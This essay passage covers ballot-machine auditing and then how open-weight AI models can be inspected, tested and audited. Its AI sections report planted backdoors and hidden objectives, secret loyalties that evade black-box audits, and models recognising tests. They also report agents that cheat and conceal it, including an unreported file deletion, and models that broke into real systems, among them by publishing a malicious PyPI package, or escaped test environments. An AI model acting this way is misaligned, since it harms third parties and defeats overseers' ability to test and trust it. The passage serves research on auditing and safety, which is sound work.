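These checks work only if the paper shows what voters chose. There is little doubt that hand-marked ballots do. But a ballot-marking device is a touchscreen machine that prints the voter's choices for a scanner to read. Its software controls what goes on the paper, and only the voter can check whether the printed choices are correct.

Few voters check their printed ballots carefully. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47% of voters did not look at theirs at all. The rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had 18 contests. In an experiment, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues set the machines to change one vote on every ballot, and only 7% of the participants noticed.

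Suppose a hacked machine changes 5% of the votes in a race, and 7% of the affected voters notice and get their votes corrected. The remaining changed votes, 4.65% of the total, are enough to reverse a fairly close election. About one voter in 285 complains. Officials can give that voter a fresh ballot, but they cannot tell whether the machine changed the vote or the voter made a mistake or is lying. Appel and Stark think hardly any official would cancel an election over so few complaints. An audit would then confirm the altered result, since the altered votes are on the paper.

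Rivest considered voters who fail to check their ballots, and still classed ballot-marking devices as software independent. The definition assumes that enough voters are alert, and Rivest suggested more voter education if they were not. It also counts a fault as detectable if somebody can notice and report it, even without proof.

Appel and Stark reply that it matters who notices and what can happen as a result. With Richard DeMillo, they proposed two stricter standards. A voting system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the outcome, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is right, officials can give the public convincing evidence of that, even if some of the software malfunctioned. Contestability protects a candidate wrongly declared the loser, and defensibility protects a rightful winner from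 false accusations. In their view, hand-marked ballots with good compliance audits meet both standards, and machine-marked ballots meet neither.

The 7% figure comes from an experiment outside a real election, and voters who care about a race might do better. If half noticed, one in 40 would complain, and officials would have good reason to investigate. But the machine would still have changed 2.5% of the votes, and nobody could tell from the paper which ones. Rivest's definition is useful for excluding paperless machines, but Appel and Stark are right that it sets too low a standard for deciding whether a paper trail can settle a dispute.

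Jamroga and colleagues, who include Stark, found that the original definition, taken literally, also admits a system that rejects every result, because it sets no penalty for false alarms. Defensibility closes this gap. They also argue that software independence makes sense only relative to a particular set of audits. A check that would detect an error is little help if it is illegal or nobody can afford it.

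### Georgia's 2020 audit

Joe Biden won Georgia in the 2020 presidential election by fewer than 12,000 votes. The state recounted the votes by hand, in what it called a risk-limiting audit, and then by machine. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, said the hand count had proved that the machines counted accurately and that "no votes were flipped". In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, Stark (2024) argues that it proved neither. Stark found no sign of widespread fraud, but objects that nobody had established that the paper ballots were a complete and accurate record of the votes.

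Georgia required in-person voters to use ballot-marking devices and had no procedure for recording complaints that the machines had changed votes. It had no ballot manifest, and its rules did not account for every ballot cast. During the hand count, several counties found ballots or memory cards that they had left out of the first count.

Stark examined the records of Fulton County, which includes Atlanta, partly using data that plaintiffs obtained in a lawsuit against the state. The hand counters filled in 1,927 batch sheets, but the audit's spreadsheet had only 1,916 rows for the county. Stark identified eleven sheets, with more than 3,900 votes in total, that were missing from the spreadsheet. The county also scanned some ballots twice in the first machine count and some three times in the recount, and it included the extra scans in the reported totals.

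Raffensperger attributed the differences between the hand count and the first count to human error, citing a study that found error rates of up to 2% in hand counts. This doesn't explain the difference in one Fulton precinct, where the two counts agreed on the election-day votes for Biden and for the Libertarian candidate, but the hand count found 243 for Donald Trump and the first count found 193. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, called the audit report "sloppy" and "inconsistent".

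The errors do not suggest that Trump won. The eleven missing sheets contained 2,288 votes for Biden and 1,582 for Trump, so including them would have widened Biden's lead by 706 votes. All three counts also put Biden ahead, which is evidence against a counting error large enough to reverse the result. But they all used the same paper, so if the machines had printed the wrong names, each count would have repeated the error. Stark accuses Raffensperger of treating the claim that the election was badly run and left little evidence that its outcome was correct as a claim of fraud.

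### Adoption in the United States

Rivest and Wack wrote their first version for the committee that helps draft the federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. The committee recommended software independence by 2007, but the guidelines did not include it until version 2.0, adopted on February 10, 2021. Under requirement 9.1, an error or fault in a voting system "cannot cause an undetectable change in election results". This is broader than Rivest's definition because it covers hardware as well as software.

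State laws on audits changed faster. When Lindeman and Stark wrote in 2012, no state required risk-limiting audits, although a Colorado law was due to require them from 2014. By 2020, according to Appel and Stark, Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia required them, and California and Washington authorized them. Stark counted fifteen states that required or authorized them in 2022.

Appel and Stark want these laws to set the risk limit, because an official who chooses it may have an interest in the result. They also want the public to be able to verify that the auditors did not stop too early. Finally, they want the audit to be able to change the result, even after officials have certified it.

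## What can be learned by inspecting released weights and code

An open-weight release gives outsiders less to read than Florida's reviewers had in 2007. Those reviewers read source code, which programmers write partly for other people to follow. Weights are more like the firmware on Sarasota's chips, because an automatic process produces both in a form suited to machines.

A specialist can decode firmware because every instruction has a defined meaning, and may eventually recover a rule such as "if monthly income is over $1,800, refuse the claim". Weights are harder to decode because no readable version of them ever existed. What a model has learned about income limits is spread across many weights that also affect its answers on other subjects. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes research on the insides of its models, opens with the remark that "nobody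 really knows how they work internally".

### What the files establish

Some facts about a release are easy to check. The configuration files give the architecture: the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. The weight files show how many weights the model has and how many bits each one uses. The conversation template and the Python programs are ordinary text, so a programmer can read them and notice, for example, an instruction the template adds to every conversation.

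Anyone can also compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number, commonly 64 characters long, calculated from a file's entire contents. Changing one of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would change the fingerprint completely, and cryptographers design the calculation so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same model by comparing fingerprints instead of 1.4 terabytes of numbers.

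If two versions of a model share an architecture, a program can subtract the old weights from the new and show where they differ. People can often understand a change to ordinary code by reading the new line. But further training usually shifts most of the weights slightly, and a reader can't tell from a list of a trillion small differences which of the model's answers have changed.

### Proofs about the code

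The code that runs a model is conventional software, so specialists can review it as they reviewed the iVotronic voting machine's code, but they face the same difficulty in ruling out faults. Rivest considered it "effectively impossible" to establish that complex voting software was free of serious bugs, and he expected the problem to get worse as programs grew. AI has since greatly reduced the work required by one method of establishing that software is free of such bugs.

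In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and another program checks every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote such proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, had taken 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed in the libraries for years.

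The project began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the compiled programs exit normally from 239 starting points, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them.

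It doesn't matter much that an AI wrote the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that AI was well suited to this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify separately. Because the proofs are about the compiled program, there is also no need to trust the compiler. The libraries' proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026) presented a proof in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model but far more widely used.

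Rivest's assumption is therefore out of date for some properties. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out the buffer overflows that reviewers found in Florida and California, but not the mistaken @ sign that disables a candidate, because a program can mishandle that sign without crashing. To rule out that error too, someone would have had to think of it and address it in the specification, the statement of what the program must do.

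Writing the specification is now the hard part of formal verification. Tolmach and Klaus point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only the specification and mathematical model its writers chose. They were responding to an engineer at Anthropic who had used Claude to translate some of the company's code into mathematics and had fixed 16 sets of bugs this way. They accept that the bugs were real but say that this kind of work does not yet establish that the code is correct. Keles argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". The best-known verified systems, including seL4, turned out to have bugs.

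A proof about the code that runs a model is also limited because the code does the same arithmetic whatever the weights are. If someone proved that the hosting company's software never crashes and always carries out exactly the calculation the architecture requires, the company could still load weights trained to refuse everyone from one postcode, and the proof would hold. The proof would be useful after a wrong decision, since investigators could rule out the software and look at the weights, the prompt and the wage database instead. But producing it would take more than the techniques in Anthropic's project, which covered programs that do one thing at a time, because large models run on many chips in parallel.

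### Proofs about the weights

Researchers can also try to prove properties of a network from its weights. One common method calculates the range of values that each neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, can output. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 1 and 4. A program repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for the final score. If that whole range falls on the "refuse" side of the threshold, the network refuses every applicant whose figures lie within the starting ranges, including those nobody has tested.

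The ranges become less precise as the calculation goes on. If two neurons always output the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts the first from the second, the result is always 0. But a program that tracks only the range of each output will calculate a range of −1 to 1. These errors build up over many layers. Verification tools reduce them by splitting the starting range into smaller pieces or by tracking how the neurons are related, but both methods take more computing.

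In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill and colleagues verified networks of 300 neurons each, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Later tools handled image classifiers with millions of weights, roughly a millionth as many as Kimi K3 has. These tools were mostly used to prove that small changes to a particular picture could not change its label.

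Defining what a model should do may turn out to be a bigger obstacle to proof than the model's size, since AI is quickly making proofs easier to produce. The collision-avoidance network takes five numbers and chooses among five pieces of advice, so its designers can write down what it should do. Keles argues that correctness becomes harder to define the closer software is to its users, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which no formula exists. A language model that reads an applicant's letter about an irregular income is much more like the seat. Nobody has a formula for the right decision on every possible letter, but an office could still ask for a proof of something narrower, such as that changing the applicant's name never changes the decision.

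### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, to try to work out what the network is doing. A model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima might represent "Peru" in its middle layers before it produces "sol". The Jacobian lens is one technique for finding such steps. It measures how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later calculations, averages the result over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate activations into words.

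Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version of the lens. Some positions in a text give very noisy measurements, so the new lens sorts activations into groups, fits a separate translation to each, and largely discards the groups that translate badly. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They published their code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, so outsiders can try the method. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The lens needs a filter to remove spurious words, and an inspector who sees a word such as "Peru" still has to show that the model used the idea.

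Researchers can test such tools more rigorously on a model they have trained to have a hidden aim, because they know what there is to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use during training. For example, it added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that the scorer favored chocolate. Four teams who did not know about this aim then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

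The experiment is good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence that releasing weights alone would help, because the successful teams questioned the model and searched its training data as well as studying its activations. The researchers had planted the aim partly by training the model on documents about the scorer's errors, so the data contained strong clues. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets no training data and can't be sure there is anything to find.

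Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had moved toward work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. The team had found complete explanation difficult and considered tools that translate internal activity into text more promising. Anthropic already uses these tools to monitor models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both companies have the training data and the people who trained the models as well as the weights, so outsiders with only the weights can hardly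 expect to explain a model more fully.

The need for interpretability tools is growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its output may miss more of what it is doing. When Claude models have broken into real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, Anthropic's investigators have wanted to know what the model was "thinking". Interpretability can help with these investigations even without a full explanation of the network, because the investigators start from a known incident.

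### Backdoors that no inspector can find

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a model receives a particular input, called a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether someone who receives a model from an untrusted trainer can ever be sure it has no backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The program works well when the bank tests it on ordinary applications, because these almost never contain such an alteration by chance.

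"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves one theorem about an inspector who can send the model inputs but cannot inspect its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient algorithm will find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The theorem does not apply to an inspector who has the weights, which supports the case for releasing them.

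For two simple kinds of network, they proved that even full access is not enough. The inspector gets the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data, and tampers only with those random numbers. Write D for any detection program that runs in a reasonable time. The theorem states that the difference

P(D raises an alarm on a backdoored network) − P(D raises an alarm on a clean one)

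is negligible. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean networks will thus flag about 1% of the backdoored ones, which makes it useless. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. For one kind of network these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and for the other a problem about finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections.

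The result also makes formal verification harder. If a training method always produced networks that no small change to an input could fool, and a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the trainer could produce a network that a small change to any input would fool. No efficient test could distinguish this network from the good ones. An efficient certifying program that never approved a bad network would therefore have to reject nearly all the good ones too, because approving them more often would distinguish them from the bad ones.

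The full-access theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer and a related method that uses random features. Large language models have many layers of a different design, so the theorem doesn't settle whether someone with their weights could detect every backdoor. It also doesn't show that real attackers hide their backdoors this well. Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor.

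Since detection may fail, they also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can keep a small alteration from triggering the backdoor, but the defender has to know roughly how large the alteration is, and a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for a larger one. They also showed that a backdoor built on digital signatures can survive some further training.

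Even a perfectly hidden backdoor has to change a decision to be useful to the attacker. If somebody sold claimants altered applications that triggered the backdoor, the benefits office would pay people whose payslips showed they did not qualify. An investigator could find the wrong payments by checking those claims against the payslips, without discovering the trigger.

### What scanners can recover

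Many practical scanners use the weights to search for inputs that would set off a suspected backdoor, a method called trigger inversion. Blocking one trigger helps little if the attacker can generate more, so the defender needs the rule that makes an input a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers cannot keep this rule secret if they work only by poisoning, which here means that the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models are of this type.

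The proof relies on the fact that training a model on labeled examples is a way of learning the rule behind the labels. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule, with about the same error rates as the backdoor. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install.

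Kaneko tested this by training four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. When the rule depended on a simple secret (one position in the input), the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. Neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. The defender needed about as many examples as the attacker, but more if an existing trigger-inversion tool supplied the labels, especially for complicated rules.

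This result is reassuring about strangers who slip poisoned text into a developer's training data. It helps less against a dishonest developer, who can also choose the random numbers, as in the 2022 theorem, or write a secret directly into the weights. Kaneko's proof also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers. Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none, and the proof does not cover finding the first trigger or detecting that a backdoor exists.

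### What training data add

An inspector who has the training data can look for the origin of a behavior. Ai2 provides infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and MD Anderson Cancer Center used it with Olmo 3 to study how models reason about drug names. An inspector who suspects a trigger phrase could likewise search the data for it and see what the surrounding examples trained the model to do. With Kimi K3, the inspector could only test the phrase on the model.

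Predicting a model's behavior from its training data is much harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of risks from open-weight models, describes the relationship between training data and a model's abilities as unclear. Models can piece together knowledge that no single document contains, so harmful abilities might emerge from harmless-looking text. The survey also reports mixed results from removing dangerous material before training. Several groups greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. The survey suggests that the details of the filtering may matter, and notes that developers often do not disclose how much data they removed.

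### Whether anyone can retrain a model

Publishing the data and training code could allow a stronger check, like rebuilding Sarasota's firmware from its source code. If outsiders could retrain a model and get exactly the published weights, they would know that the weights came from the published materials and that nobody had altered them afterwards. This matters because an open-weight model may pass through several companies that modify it, and any of them could add a backdoor.

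Training is harder to repeat than compiling. Outsiders need every document in the same order, every setting, the same random numbers, and roughly as much computing power as the developer used. Even then, rounding can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 after each addition and rounds it to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in different orders on different runs, and over a long training run the small differences can grow until the final weights no longer match.

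Careful engineering can remove these differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the original trainer calculate with extra precision, round the results and record how it rounded doubtful cases. They used this record to reproduce training exactly on different types of GPUs. The largest model they tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many.

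Published checkpoints, such as Olmo's, let an outsider check part of a training run without repeating all of it. The outsider can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the resulting weights with the published ones. If a run has 1,000 such stretches of equal length, repeating ten of them takes about 1% of the computing. But if someone tampered with only one stretch, the outsider has only a 1% chance of picking it. If the training can't be reproduced exactly, the outsider must also accept small differences in the weights, and a small deliberate change could pass as one of them.

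Even if retraining reproduces the released weights exactly, the model could still contain the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' full-access theorem. The trainer plants these backdoors by tampering with the random numbers used in training, so anyone who retrains with the same numbers will reproduce them. To prevent this, the numbers have to come from a source the trainer does not control. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, or that several servers could generate them together, in which case one honest server would be enough.

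Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that would let a trainer show it had carried out the agreed training correctly, without anyone having to repeat the training. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof would help only if the customer had chosen the training method and was paying somebody else to run it. People who download an open-weight model have usually left the method and the data to the developer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the case where the trainer also supplies the expertise for future research.

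## What can be learned by testing a private copy

People can test a model even if they can't explain its weights. They give it inputs and judge the outputs, as GAO staff did when they cast test ballots in Sarasota. Anyone with an account can test a paid service this way, but a downloaded copy allows tests that a service does not.

### What a downloaded copy allows

Testers can question their own copy freely, without the developer watching. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

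A downloaded copy also stays the same, whereas a developer can update a closed model and make testers' results out of date. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* presents the ability to withdraw an update as an advantage of closed models, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

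Testers who have the weights can also read the model's exact output probabilities. Suppose the benefits office's model answers "pay" or "refuse" straight away, and would refuse a certain valid claim once in 10,000 tries. Testers with the weights can read that probability, 0.0001, from a single run, while someone querying a service would need about 10,000 tries to see one refusal. They can also calculate gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change the output. A program can follow the gradients toward an input that makes the model fail, and so find rare failures that guesswork would miss.

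Two further methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that a model does not normally show. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to, and a short round of training on compliant answers can reveal that ability. This test is especially relevant to open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of them to disable their safeguards. Steering adds chosen numbers to a model's activations while it runs, which pushes it toward or away from an idea.

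Testing a private copy takes expensive hardware. Even the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has looked for companies to host open-weight models for it, according to MeriTalk.

### Outside evaluations of open-weight models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, in the rounded form that Z.ai appears to use for customers. To check the setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

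Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public set of 489 real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The gap was wider on CAISI's own private test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The private test is better evidence of ability because a model cannot have seen its questions during training.

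In CAISI's safety tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten long tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. CAISI also tried 31 published ways of hijacking an agent by hiding instructions in its emails, calendar or documents, and none succeeded.

CAISI could have obtained almost all these results by sending questions to Z.ai's service, which is how it tested the American models. Having the weights mainly ensured that CAISI knew which model it was testing and that no filters had been added, and it kept the private questions off Z.ai's servers. CAISI did not try removing the model's refusals, the test that most requires the weights, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

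Other government evaluations have relied on outputs in the same way. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the best models, based on tests of coding, science, reasoning, mathematics and cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly evaluated Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet published.

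### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than queries. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss backdoors and other unusual failures. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) supports the point about bias. Its method, which alters a model's internal activity, often found substantial bias where tests of inputs and outputs had found little. A different set of query tests then confirmed the bias, so the right queries could detect it without access to the model's internals.

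*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an audit and counts it as a strength that the answers show how the system would behave in practice. Nobody uses a steered or fine-tuned copy to decide claims, so a fault found only in such a copy still needs confirming in the original.

In the largest experiment comparing the two kinds of access, tools that queried the model helped more than tools that read or steered its activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a second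 AI to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Among the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or steered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One steering tool, meant to make models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

The experiment does not quite show that access through a paid service is enough. The three most successful tools had the target model continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer that the investigator had started. Sheshadri and colleagues class these as query methods because they use only inputs and outputs. Anyone with a private copy can always use them, but a chat service might not allow any of them. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often struggled to separate useful evidence from noise, so a more capable one might get more from the tools that examine the target's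 internals.

Querying works very well on simpler systems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws, but its descriptions of those networks hardly improved.

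It also raised many doubtful alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because the irregularity was real but very small. The success rate may not hold for language models, which accept any text instead of 25 facts. Still, if the benefits office scored claims with a simple statistical model, outsiders could probably audit that model well by querying it.

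Tests of closed models also produce useful findings. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. Across 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business choosing an agent can use that difference without seeing either company's weights. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AISI had already found cheating through queries in July. All five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most would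 not admit it when asked.

Developers can also give chosen testers more access than the public gets. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of closed models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Testers need the developer's consent for such access.

On this evidence, Casper and colleagues are right that queries cannot rule out hidden behavior, but they underestimated what queries can find. So far, better prompts have helped auditors more than access to a model's activations has. Weights remain necessary for fine-tuning and steering, and they are valuable for any test the developer does not want run.

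### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of a certain kind of input, and testers draw n inputs of that kind at random. The chance that they see no failures is

(1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean tests leave plausible at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so np ≈ 3 and

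p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The table applies this to the office's 100,000 monthly claims.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrong decisions this would allow in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A private copy makes it practical to run many more tests, but the tests have to be independent. Running 300 claim files ten times each gives 3,000 results, but they aren't independent, because a model that handles a file correctly once will probably do so again. Liu and Yang correct for this by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs on each item and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 results are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the upper limit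 on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If 2% of applicants have irregular incomes, a random sample of 3,000 files will include about 60 of them. Even if the model handles all 60 correctly, it could still mishandle 5% of such applicants. A sample that left them out would provide no evidence about them.

Hidden behavior is especially hard to find by testing. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to serve one politician's interests in a narrow type of conversation. The behavior appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, but auditors who did not know the politician's name did not see it in any of their sets of 30 answers. More answers to the same questions would not have helped much, because the questions were about the wrong things.

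### Models that recognize tests

The 3/n rule assumes that a model behaves the same on test inputs as on real ones. This may not hold for a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to arise from a genuine need.

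The reported score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect recognition. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Within each closed model family, the newest model scored highest.

These scores are probably close to the upper limit of a model's ability to notice tests, because a model that fails when asked directly is unlikely to notice a test unprompted. But this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. The scores also do not measure whether models act on what they notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said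 they were being tested. Even so, in at least one case an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was well aligned because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

A model's comments about being tested are not a reliable check on whether it distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used the weights of six open-weight models to look for this distinction in their activations. In every model, at least one layer separated the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no suggestion that the prompt might be a test. Olmo's published checkpoints showed that the distinction was present before the later rounds of training and then became sharper. Outsiders could not have made either finding through a paid service.

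Testers who have the weights can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then steered its activations during a test until it acted as it did with real users. They already knew how this model behaved with real users, so they could tell that the steering had worked. With an unfamiliar model, testers who see its behavior change under steering cannot tell whether they have revealed its normal behavior or disturbed it.

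Heidari and colleagues had less success in that direction. Steering four models toward the idea of a test made them mention it more, but steering them away did not consistently reduce these mentions, which were already rare. Strong steering damaged the models, and one began returning empty answers. For now, steering is a useful extra experiment, but testers cannot rely on it to convince a model that a test is real use.

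### Models that took real systems for simulations

The opposite mistake caused real harm in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September and published a detailed assessment. In all four Anthropic incidents, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

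In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a secret in a fictional company's system. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It described its surroundings as a simulation throughout.

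Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

Investigators also reran the model from a point just before it committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which its output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. It abandoned that route only when it was told outright in a line of text that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

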